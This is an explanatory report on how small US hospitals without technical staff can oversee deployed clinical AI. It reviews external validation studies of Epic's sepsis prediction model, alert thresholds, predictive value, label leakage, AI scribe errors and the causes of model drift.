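# Overseeing deployed clinical AI models in hospitals without technical staff

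## Clinical prediction models and the work of overseeing them

A clinical prediction model is software that turns patient data into a risk score or classification for use in care. Hospitals use these models to identify inpatients who may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, or patients who are likely to need readmission after discharge. Many come from the hospital's electronic health record (EHR) vendor. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 69% of US hospitals used predictive AI in 2025 and 77% used generative AI, which writes text. Overseeing these tools means checking that they still work on the hospital's own patients once they are in use, and acting when they do not.

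A hypothetical hospital has 25 inpatient beds, the upper limit for a critical access hospital, which is a US legal category of small, mostly rural hospital. It switches on the sepsis alert that came with its record system. A year later, the nurses remember many alerts, some of them useful, but nobody can tell a board member how many patients with sepsis the alert missed. The data needed to answer are probably in the record system, but the hospital has no informatics staff, meaning employees who can extract its data, test a model on it and change how the model is set up.

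### From patient data to alert

The sepsis model of Epic Systems, the leading US EHR vendor, shows how such an alert works. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) describes its second version. Every 15 minutes, the software reads 66 features in each patient's record and computes a new score from 0 to 100. (The first version used demographic, radiology, laboratory and medication data, according to *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*.) The second version calculates the score with a long series of small decision trees, each correcting some of the error left by the earlier ones. A higher score means a higher risk, but the score is not a probability, so a score of 40 does not mean a 40% chance of sepsis.

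When the score reaches the alert threshold, a warning prompts the clinician to consider treating for sepsis. The clinician may examine the patient, order tests, start antibiotics or dismiss the warning. Many hospitals let staff mute the alert for some hours. A correct score helps the patient only if every later step also works.

Each health system chooses its own threshold, and Epic suggests 25 for a first evaluation. A lower threshold catches more cases but produces more false alerts. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) studied four US health systems and found that, to catch 60% of sepsis cases, one needed a threshold of 14 and another needed 37. They differed even though the model had undergone local fine-tuning at all four, which adjusts the vendor's model using the site's past data. A hospital that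 copies a neighbor's threshold or keeps the suggested value therefore does not know what share of cases it will catch. It can find out by running the model in silent mode, with the output hidden from clinicians, and comparing the scores with what happened to the patients, as Tuttle and colleagues did.

### Five measures and 1,000 patients

Tuttle and colleagues examined 31,951 hospital stays at one teaching hospital and two community hospitals around Boston. Patients developed sepsis in 3.3% of these stays. The table shows the results at a threshold of 25, scaled to 1,000 patients and rounded to whole people. Each stay counts once, however many alerts it produced.

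| | Developed sepsis | Did not develop sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| No alert | 13 | 847 | 860 |
| Total | 33 | 967 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 20 of 33, or 62% before rounding the patient counts. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the model does not flag, here 847 of 967, or 87.6%. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged patients who have or later develop the condition. Here it is 20 of 140, or 14.5% before rounding the counts, which means about six false alerts for every true one.

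PPV falls when a condition is rare, even if the model separates sick from well exactly as before. Suppose that only 10 of the 1,000 patients develop sepsis. With the same sensitivity the model flags 6 of them. The other 990 patients still produce false alerts at the old rate of 12.4%, which makes 123. PPV drops to 6 of 129, under 5%. In general:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

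When sepsis is less common, a model produces fewer true alerts but about as many false ones, because the number of patients without sepsis hardly changes, so its positive predictive value (PPV) falls. PPV depends just as much on specificity, which also varies between hospitals, so a small hospital cannot work out its PPV from its sepsis rate alone. At the same 60% sensitivity, Wong and colleagues found a PPV of 20% at the Cleveland system with the lowest sepsis rate and only 13% at the University of Michigan, where sepsis was more than twice as common. Specificity was 96% in Cleveland and 83% in Michigan.

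The staff of the 25-bed hospital see only the top row of the table. They can calculate PPV if someone follows up the 140 alerts. Sensitivity is harder to measure because the 13 missed patients are among the 860 who set off no alert, and someone has to search all of those records for sepsis. The search needs a definition that a computer can apply. Tuttle and colleagues counted a case when the record showed an order for a culture of blood or another body fluid, an order for antibiotics, and a worsening of at least two points on a short bedside score of organ function. Wong and colleagues used a similar rule with a fuller organ score, and they note that it leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated. Even a careful count can therefore miss patients whom both the model and the clinicians overlooked.

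The other two measures use the scores directly and need no threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. At the Boston hospitals, AUROC was 0.86 when the researchers counted each stay once and 0.62 when they judged every score separately. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) stress in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that no AUROC value shows a model is useful, because the measure doesn't account for the consequences of false alerts and missed cases.

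Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which events occur. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a risk of 10%, about 10 of them will have the event. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues give the example of a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, yet 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Dividing every prediction by 100 would not change the AUROC, because the patients would stay in the same order, but a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. Epic's sepsis score is not a probability, so a hospital has to work out from its own records how often patients who score 25 go on to develop sepsis.

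### Tools that write text

Generative tools do not fit into such a table. The most common in hospitals is the ambient scribe. *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals*, a notice from England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, describes it as software that captures a conversation between clinician and patient, transcribes it and generates structured text. Other assistants built on language models summarize charts or draft replies to patients. These tools produce free text with no score or threshold, and a note that is mostly correct can still contain an error.

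Checking the accuracy of an AI scribe's notes requires a reader who knows what happened in the consultation. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them (under 5%). They looked for accidental inclusions, accidental omissions, hallucinations (statements that the software invented) and bias, and graded each error by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it. *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting* reports that omissions are the most common error across such studies. Omissions are also hard to catch when reading a note, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

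The software can also change without any action by the hospital. *Regulating the drafting fiction* (Atiku, 2026) reviewed 74 official documents on AI scribes. One of them, a report of tests in the English National Health Service, found suppliers' accuracy "not consistent over time" because they regularly update their algorithms. An update can change the kind of error as well as the number. *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* reports that when the developers of an intensive care scribe moved to a larger language model, its notes became more accurate and longer, but the longer notes tended to contain more wrong additions. Clinicians who had learned to look for gaps would then have to look for wrong additions.

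Kellogg, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models require a new form of oversight*, argue that general language models differ more fundamentally from prediction models. Developers train a sepsis model for one task on one population, so everyone should expect drift, a change in patients, data, care or software that makes a deployed model perform differently than it did in testing. A general language model has no target population to drift from, and its behavior with a new group of patients is hard to predict. Hospitals may not know when a vendor has updated it. Kellogg and colleagues therefore propose monitoring shared abilities, such as summarizing, across all the tools that use them. They imagine a hospital with three summarizing tools that each occasionally leave something out. The errors look random in each tool, but together they show that the model drops information when its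 input is too long. This approach suits a large hospital with many tools and the staff to pool reports better than a small one with a single AI scribe.

Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than comparable hospitals to use predictive AI, but found no clear gap for generative AI.

### Five tasks

*AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026), a Duke University white paper, describes what a health system should do once a clinical AI tool is in use. The work consists of five tasks, which require different people.

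| Task | Skill | Data access | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing which models are running | Reading contracts and release notes | List of active EHR functions and their versions | To make departments and vendors declare their tools |
| Measuring performance | Statistics, and a clinical definition of the outcome | Stored scores with their times, linked to outcomes | To obtain the data, from the vendor if need be |
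| Noticing harm in single cases | Clinical judgment, and awareness that a model was involved | The patient's record and alert history | To report a case and have it reviewed |
| Finding the cause | Incident investigation, and knowledge of the model's inputs | Logs of inputs, versions and clinicians' responses | To question staff and get answers from the vendor |
| Changing or switching off the model | Configuring the EHR, and planning care without the tool | Current settings and the findings of the investigation | To change the threshold, suspend use or demand a fix |

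It can be hard for a hospital to know which models it is running, because AI often arrives inside an upgrade that nobody bought as AI. *AI Governance Is No Longer Optional* (Batchelder and Dale, 2026) describes how North Country Hospital, a critical access hospital in northern Vermont without a data science department, set up a committee to deal with this. The committee asks who owns each tool, who validates it, how the hospital will know whether it is working and what happens if it fails. These are the right questions, and clinicians and managers can ask them. But the article, which a consulting firm sponsored and its principal co-wrote, gives no performance figures for any tool, so it does not show that the hospital can answer them. Hospitals also need to know which version of each model they are running. According to Epic, 731 hospitals used the second version of its sepsis model in August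 2025, while more than 100 organizations still used the first. Wong and colleagues found the first version less accurate at every site.

To measure a model's performance, the hospital fills in the table of 1,000 patients with its own numbers. Local validation means testing a model on data from the hospital that uses it, and post-deployment monitoring means repeating such checks after the model enters care. Joyce and colleagues want the hospital to decide before launch which result would trigger action. A single figure can still mislead, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists incomplete logs and averages that hide clinically important errors among the ways monitoring fails.

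Noticing harm in a single case doesn't require statistics, but somebody has to suspect the software. When a model fails to raise an alert, the result looks like an ordinary late diagnosis. Patients often spot other kinds of harm first, but they usually don't know that a model was involved. Duke Health, Duke University's health system, has added an AI flag to its ordinary form for reporting safety events. When a report is flagged, a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI team join the investigation.

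To find the cause of a failure, staff have to work back from the response to the data. If a patient's sepsis was missed, the score may have stayed below the threshold, a colleague may have muted the alert after an earlier false alarm, or the clinician may have dismissed the warning. A slow laboratory can also leave some patients without a usable score, because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour of care until a blood count is available. Each cause needs a different remedy, and staff can tell them apart only with a log of scores, alerts and responses.

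Changing or switching off the model is partly technical work, but it mostly depends on who has the authority to decide. For AI in radiology, *Keeping an Eye on AI* gives this authority to a group of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers, who can restrict or suspend a tool and require the vendor to update it. A nurse who distrusts a sepsis alert can ignore it, but the next shift will get the same alerts. Joyce and colleagues add that the hospital needs a plan for care without the tool, since staff may have come to rely on it.

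Joyce and colleagues call for every tool, including those from vendors, to have one owner who knows the clinical work and another who knows the technology, with a separate team overseeing both owners. Their paper grew out of a workshop whose participants included staff from Duke Health, UNC Health, Epic and Google. In a 25-bed hospital, the same two or three people would have to fill all of these roles.

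### Independent and system-owned hospitals

A hospital's capacity to oversee a model depends on its affiliation as well as its size. A 25-bed hospital in a large health system may share the system's record software and central analysts, who can test the model, set the threshold and read the vendor's release notes for every site at once. An independent hospital of the same size has only its own employees and whatever help it can buy or persuade others to give.

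Using survey data, Richwine and colleagues found that, other things being equal, hospitals in a system were 24 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use predictive AI. Among hospitals that used it, system members were 43 percentage points more likely to have developed some of it themselves. The researchers suspect that "self-developed" mostly means modified versions of commercial tools, but modifying a model still requires someone with access to its settings and data. The survey does not show whether that person spends any time on the system's smallest hospitals.

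Central staff may also miss problems at a small site. Tuttle and colleagues pooled data from their three hospitals and broke the results down by age, sex and race, but not by hospital. A large teaching hospital can contribute so much of the pooled data that the model could fail at a small rural hospital without noticeably changing the average. A local manager who suspects a problem may also have to ask headquarters to change a threshold that applies to the whole system. Belonging to a system may give a small hospital access to technical skill, provided that someone in the system looks at that hospital's patients separately.

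The independent hospital has no such source to call on. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review of published studies, concludes that most hospitals lack the infrastructure and trained people to supervise AI continually. *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States* adds that rural sites have too little data, and data too poor in quality, to test predictive models robustly. Some guidance assumes that others will do part of the work. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), for example, has developers track drift while the adopting organization checks that the tool is safe in its clinical work. That division still leaves the hospital to notice harm, investigate it and decide when to stop, and it depends on the developer seeing what happens to patients in a 25-bed hospital. It also leaves open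 who performs each of the five tasks when there are no informatics staff.

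## What outside tests of sepsis models found

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The company reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83, but nobody outside Epic had to confirm that figure. According to STAT's newsletter *Breaking News* (2022), the model went on sale without third-party testing or review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). No independent system tracked how it performed across hospitals afterwards. Most of what hospitals now know about its accuracy comes from researchers who tested it on their own patients.

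### The Michigan test of 2021

Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan made the model's problems widely known with *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021). They compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes in 38,455 hospitalizations at the university's hospital between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7%.

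The AUROC was 0.63, well below Epic's range. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%) but missed 1,709 of those with sepsis (67%). Only 843 of the flagged stays involved sepsis, a PPV of 12%, so clinicians would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one case. The second version's suggested threshold of 25 can't be compared with this 6 because the two versions calculate their 0-to-100 scores differently.

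The researchers also checked how often an alert could have changed a patient's care. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received timely antibiotics, or 7% of all the septic patients. Most of the other septic patients it flagged were already getting treatment.

### Why Epic's figure was higher

Part of the gap came from how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic's developers identified cases from billing codes, although hospitals and departments bill for sepsis in different ways. They also set the start of sepsis as the time when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians had recognized, at the time they recognized it. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would probably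 have counted as not having sepsis. Singh disagreed with Epic about what counts as sepsis and when it begins, but did not accuse the company of miscalculating.

The model's inputs made this worse because they included antibiotic orders. When a doctor who suspects sepsis orders antibiotics, the order raises the score, and the alert then prompts the doctor to consider sepsis. Such a model can look accurate in an evaluation while giving clinicians no new information. Researchers call this label leakage because the data used to make the prediction already contain information about the answer.

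Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the accuracy depended on this. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at the same Michigan hospital and calculated the results three times, each time leaving out more of the late scores. The alert threshold was again 6, within Epic's recommended range of 5 to 8.

| Scores counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | PPV |
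|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before clinicians ordered any test or treatment for sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Every row covers the same patients and software. The researchers treated an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate, which can build up in the blood during severe illness, as a sign of clinical suspicion. In 85% of the hospital stays with sepsis, clinicians placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When the researchers counted only the scores from before the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

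Some of this drop would be expected of any model, because the record holds less information early in a stay. To allow for this, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about clinicians' orders. When they removed the models' later scores, the simple model's AUROC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell further, from 0.62 to 0.47. The simple model also came strikingly close to Epic's before patients met the sepsis criteria.

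The same product in the same hospital can have an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.47 depending on which scores are included, so a hospital that receives an accuracy figure from a vendor needs to know which ones the vendor used.

### The first version at other hospitals

Michigan's hospital treats unusually sick patients, so the model might have done better elsewhere. Lyons and colleagues (2023) compared its performance at nine hospitals in one network. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. Lyons and colleagues suggested that sepsis models may be most useful in hospitals with less severely ill patients, which would benefit small hospitals.

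The figures for each hospital only loosely support the pattern of lower AUROCs where sepsis is more common. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained these figures from Lyons's team for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUROC was lowest, at 0.54 and 0.56, in the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and highest, at 0.72, in two where 4% to 5% did. But one hospital with a sepsis rate of 8.2% had an AUROC of 0.70, while another with a rate of 6.5% had only 0.60. A small hospital might get a better result than Michigan's but could not assume it would, especially since even the smallest of the nine hospitals contributed almost 34,000 admissions.

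*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* found that the model performed poorly across 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston in 2023. Within six hours of an alert, sensitivity was 14.7% and PPV was 7.6%. Over the entire hospital stay, sensitivity rose to 41.5% and PPV to 31.4%, but these figures include alerts that came too late. Among patients who had both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts appeared after sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes. The researchers suspect that their mostly Hispanic and Black patients differed from those on whom Epic built the model, though they give no accuracy figures by group.

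Patel and colleagues also combined the published tests of the first version of the sepsis model and found a pooled AUROC of 0.65 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 0.70). The whole interval is below the range Epic reported. The readmission and end-of-life models also fell short of Epic's figures.

The pooled figure covers 922,754 patients but few places. Of its eleven sets of results, nine come from Lyons's network and two from Michigan, where the study periods overlap. It excludes the Houston study, which reported no AUROC. Patel and colleagues estimate that more than 99% of the variation between the results reflects real differences rather than chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to what any one hospital should expect.

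Epic replied that the review mostly covered its first-generation models. A spokesperson told TechTarget (*Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*) that the current sepsis model has tools for adapting it to each site, and that Epic already advises customers to validate and customize its models. The reply is fair about the second version, which has now had several outside tests.

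### The second version at four health systems

Epic released the new version in November 2022. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* described the changes, using company documents. The model relied less on antibiotic orders and used a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins. Epic also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own data before using it. These changes address the main faults the Michigan researchers found.

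Wong and colleagues tested the new version on 227,091 encounters (hospital stays and emergency visits) at four health systems, each of which had first fine-tuned the model. To compare the systems fairly, the researchers calculated the PPV at the score cutoff that caught 60% of each system's sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | One academic | One academic | Six academic and community | One safety-net |
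| Encounters | 32,642 | 36,211 | 54,420 | 103,818 |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Septic encounters excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The second version performed better than the first at every site and every threshold. The first version, which ran silently during the study, had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.84 and a PPV of 7% to 14% at the same sensitivity. When the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the second version's AUROC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90.

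The model did best at the two systems that were not purely academic, Emory and MetroHealth (which treats many patients who cannot pay). Between 60% and 72% of sepsis cases there began in the emergency department, compared with 39% to 44% at Michigan and Oregon. Wong and colleagues think the model recognizes sepsis more easily when patients arrive with it than when it develops during a long and complicated stay. A small hospital that transfers its sickest patients is probably more like Emory and MetroHealth in where its sepsis cases begin, but the study can't confirm this because it included no such hospital as a separate site. The alerts were also live throughout the study and may have prompted some of the orders that define a sepsis case, a problem that also affects later monitoring in general.

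### A threshold of 25

Epic's suggested starting threshold of 25 would have had opposite effects at Michigan and Emory. At Michigan, the model caught 60% of cases at a threshold of 14. Raising the threshold to 25 would remove the alert for every patient whose score peaked between 14 and 24, so the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases. Clinicians would also see fewer alerts, and they might well be pleased, since nothing on their screens would show the additional missed cases.

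At Emory, 60% of sepsis cases reached a score of at least 37. Lowering the threshold to 25 would catch more of them, but it would also interrupt clinicians with an alert for every patient whose score peaked between 25 and 36. Even at 37, three in four flagged patients at Emory did not have sepsis.

A lower threshold does not help patients who have no usable score. Scores from the first hour of care vary too much without a blood count, and Epic advises disregarding them. Wong and colleagues followed this advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no count. This exclusion removed 30% of all septic encounters at Michigan.

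The 60% sensitivity in the table therefore applies only to the patients who remained. If the excluded patients count as missed, the model caught about 42% of all septic patients at Michigan and 54% at Emory. These lower figures may overstate the harm, because some people who meet the criteria within an hour are obviously ill when they arrive and don't need software to flag them. But the gap between the reported and adjusted sensitivity depends on how fast a hospital can draw blood and run the test, which Wong and colleagues say varies with clinical workflows, patient volume and access to a laboratory. A small hospital with a slow laboratory at night could have a large gap without knowing it.

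### Two critical access hospitals and three definitions

The best evidence about very small hospitals comes from Mass General Brigham, a large health system in Massachusetts. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, 2026) trained the second version on about 250,000 of the system's past encounters, then ran it in silent mode on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals, including two critical access hospitals.

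At the two critical access hospitals combined, 102 of 11,215 encounters (0.9%) involved sepsis. The AUROC was 0.89 (confidence interval 0.86 to 0.92), as high as in the system overall. This suggests that a model trained across a large system can rank patients well at the system's smallest sites. But alerts would be less reliable there because sepsis is so rare. PPV, averaged over all thresholds, was roughly 12% at the critical access hospitals and 25% at the academic ones.

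An independent hospital could not easily repeat this. Patel and colleagues report that Epic recommends using at least 35,000 encounters to adapt the second version to a site. The two critical access hospitals together took five and a half months to record 11,215 encounters, most of them probably emergency visits that ended without admission. At the same rate per hospital, one hospital would need almost three years to reach 35,000.

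Dutta and colleagues also showed how much the result depends on the definition of sepsis. They scored the same predictions against three definitions that US researchers and agencies use: Sepsis-3, which they had used to train the model; SEP-1, a federal measure of hospital quality; and a surveillance definition from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Definition | Share of encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
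|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| CDC surveillance definition | 2.0% | 0.85 |

In the same group of patients, more than twice as many count as septic under Sepsis-3 as under SEP-1. If two hospitals use different definitions, or one hospital changes its definition from one year to the next, the results being compared may differ for reasons unrelated to the model.

Accuracy under Sepsis-3 did not fall when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before the first lactate order. Clinicians often order lactate tests when they first begin to worry. The new version seems much less dependent on clinicians' suspicions than the old one, but some dependence may remain.

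The alert burden also remained high. The threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity was 9, far below Epic's suggested 25. At 9, the model caught 82% of cases, flagged 21% of all encounters and had a PPV of 11%. For patients admitted through the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18, and the model flagged more than a third of them. No threshold gave a PPV above 50%.

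### Counting stays or counting scores

Most of these studies count each hospital stay once, but clinicians have to respond to alerts one at a time. Tuttle and colleagues compared the two measures using the standard version of the new model, which their Boston hospitals had not fine-tuned. The AUROC was 0.86 per stay but only 0.62 per prediction. When they simulated muting further alerts for eight hours after each one, it fell to 0.53, close to chance.

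To count by stay, the researchers gave each patient a single score. This was the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients who did not develop sepsis, the highest score of the entire stay. This method makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. If a patient sets off a false alert on Monday and develops sepsis on Wednesday, Monday's alert does not count against the model. And patients without sepsis had a median stay of 4.7 hours, so most of them had little time to set off a false alert.

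To count by prediction, the researchers moved through each stay hour by hour, starting two hours after admission. At each hour, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. An alert now had to identify the right patient at the right time. Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of alerts that were correct, fell from 14.5% to about 4%, or 24 false alerts for every correct one.

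Suppose a patient develops sepsis 30 hours after admission. Her score first reaches 25 at hour 21 and rises further at hour 26. The model correctly flagged her if results are counted by stay. If they are counted by prediction, the alert at hour 21 is false, because sepsis did not begin within eight hours, and the alert at hour 26 is correct. But if the hospital mutes the system for eight hours after an alert to spare its staff, the clinician sees only the false alert, because the system is silent until hour 29. Tuttle and colleagues think this happens often, because patients who later develop sepsis tend to set off false alerts beforehand.

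Other teams found smaller gaps. Wong and colleagues measured per-prediction AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for sepsis within 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues measured one of 0.84 for sepsis within 8 hours. Both teams used fine-tuned models, which may explain part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy separately for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which may have lowered their figure.

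The right way to count depends on how a hospital uses the score. A hospital that uses it to put patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay can reasonably count by stay, and Wong and colleagues found that it would have to assess four to eight alerts for each case. If the hospital expects a nurse to respond to each alert because sepsis may begin within 12 hours, the number rises to between 21 and 35. A small hospital with two nurses on a night shift needs the second figure, but vendors and researchers more often publish figures counted by stay.

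### Whether the alerts help patients

Accuracy alone doesn't determine whether a sepsis score helps patients, because even a mediocre score can be useful if it gets the right person to the bedside. The strongest evidence for Epic's alerts is a randomized trial at MetroHealth by Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues, in *Improving Timeliness of Antibiotic Administration*. It ran from August to December 2019, when only the first version of the model existed. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that clinicians could see the alerts for 285 emergency patients, while the system silenced them for another 313.

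Case Western Reserve University reported that patients in the alert group received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of the hospital. But Hospital Healthcare reported no statistically significant difference in length of stay or hospital deaths. Tarabichi argued that his team had tested the score as hospitals would use it, while studies like Michigan's had tested it in isolation.

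This is a serious objection to judging a model by its AUROC alone, but the trial does not show that the alert would work equally well elsewhere. The alert also notified an emergency department pharmacist, who could help get the antibiotics to the patient, and a hospital with no pharmacist on duty at night can't do this overnight. The model may also have been more accurate in the trial. In a later study that Dutta and colleagues cite, Currey and Tarabichi (2025) found an AUROC of 0.77 for the first version in a safety-net emergency department, compared with 0.63 in the 2021 Michigan test. The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

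Other studies of outcomes are weaker, and their results conflict. Cull and colleagues (2023) compared patients before and after a hospital introduced an alert based on the first version, and found that the odds of dying in the hospital from sepsis were 44% lower afterward. Dutta and colleagues point out that the study identified cases from billing codes. If a new alert makes staff look harder for sepsis, they will find and bill for more mild cases, and the death rate among recorded cases will fall even if the same number of people die. The Hospitalist (2022) reported a study of more than 200 emergency patients, which found that Epic's model made little difference to how quickly patients received antibiotics. Dutta and colleagues say researchers still need to study how the second version affects patients.

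Wong and colleagues note that several other sepsis models have better reported accuracy than Epic's. One is Sepsis Watch, which Duke Health developed. Valan and colleagues (2025) tested it at Summa Health, a community health system in Ohio. Such tests are useful because they show how a model performs outside the academic hospital that built it. But Summa is a system with several sites, so this test did not cover small independent hospitals.

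### Who found the faults

Academic teams and large public health systems found nearly all of these problems, using their own hospitals' data. In the 2024 Michigan study, the model had already stored a score for every patient, so the researchers only had to extract and analyze the data (University of Michigan, *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection*, 2024). A hospital without informatics staff has nobody who can do that. The Houston team included members of the county health system's own informatics department. At Mass General Brigham, the researchers wrote database queries for three definitions of sepsis and checked them by reviewing 35 patient records.

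None of the main test sites was a small independent hospital. The two critical access hospitals in Massachusetts belonged to a system that trained the model, ran the test and wrote the paper, so their results show what the software can do with that support. There are no published results from hospitals of the same size using the model without such support.

The tests also came late. The Michigan results appeared about three years after Epic released the first version, and the four-system study more than three years after the second. Until then, hospitals had to rely on Epic's own figures or on what their clinicians noticed. STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that the first version sent so many alerts that doctors ignored them or hospitals turned them off. Those reactions are evidence of false alarms but don't show whether the model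 missed cases of sepsis.

Many organizations kept using the first version of Epic's sepsis model long after its faults were public. According to Epic's figures, 125 organizations used the first version in May 2025 and 78 used the second. By August, 95 organizations, averaging nearly eight hospitals each, used the second version, while more than 100 still used the first. Epic's figures do not show how large the organizations still using the first version are or whether any of them have tested it. An organization that has not tested it can only estimate that its AUROC there is between 0.54 and 0.84, the range other hospitals found for predictions made before sepsis began.

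## Detecting a failing model when patients are few

Researchers needed tens of thousands of hospital stays and about three years to show how poorly the first version of Epic's sepsis model performed. Post-deployment monitoring aims to catch a failure sooner, while the model is in use. In a small hospital, few patients develop the condition that the model predicts, so the model's measured performance varies a lot by chance, however good the software is, and staff can mistake a real decline for chance variation.

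### What causes drift

A change in the patients can change how often a model sends alerts. In early 2020 hospitals canceled planned surgery, and the remaining patients were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from Epic's first sepsis model in the three weeks before and after hospitals saw their first COVID-19 case. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. Total alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The University of Michigan paused its alerts after nurses reported getting too many. The researchers did not test the model's accuracy, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct.

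Hospitals can also change their laboratory testing, and it is hard to guess in advance which changes will matter. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) built a model that predicts death in hospital, using records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. At one hospital, doctors began ordering fewer D-dimer tests (used to look for blood clots) and fewer BNP tests (used to look for heart failure). After these changes, the model's AUROC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Two other hospitals switched to a more sensitive test for troponin (used to detect heart damage), and the researchers found no resulting shift in the data.

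Better treatment or prevention can make a model overestimate patients' risk. *Use of Electronic Clinical Data to Track Incidence and Mortality* (Shappell, Klompas and colleagues, 2023) followed five Massachusetts hospitals from March 2020 to November 2022. Among patients with sepsis caused by COVID-19, the death rate fell from 33.4% in the first quarter to 14.9% in the last. Vaccines and new treatments arrived in that time, and the virus changed. A model trained on the first wave would have predicted more than twice as many deaths in this group as occurred in the last quarter.

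Sometimes the link between a patient's signs and the outcome changes. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model that uses emergency triage data to predict which patients will need a bed. The model had been trained on data from 2016 and 2017, and the study ran it on data from the next six years. It still ranked patients well, with an average AUROC of 0.875. But the same triage findings no longer implied the same chance of admission, and the average daily error in the number of beds rose from 0.04 to 7.42, mostly because of the years 2020 to 2022.

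The last cause is a software update, which can change results overnight without anyone at the hospital knowing. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) examines a commercial AI tool for breast screening in the UK. After a software upgrade to the mammography machines, the tool recalled about three times as many women for further tests, although the AI itself had not changed. It needed a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software.

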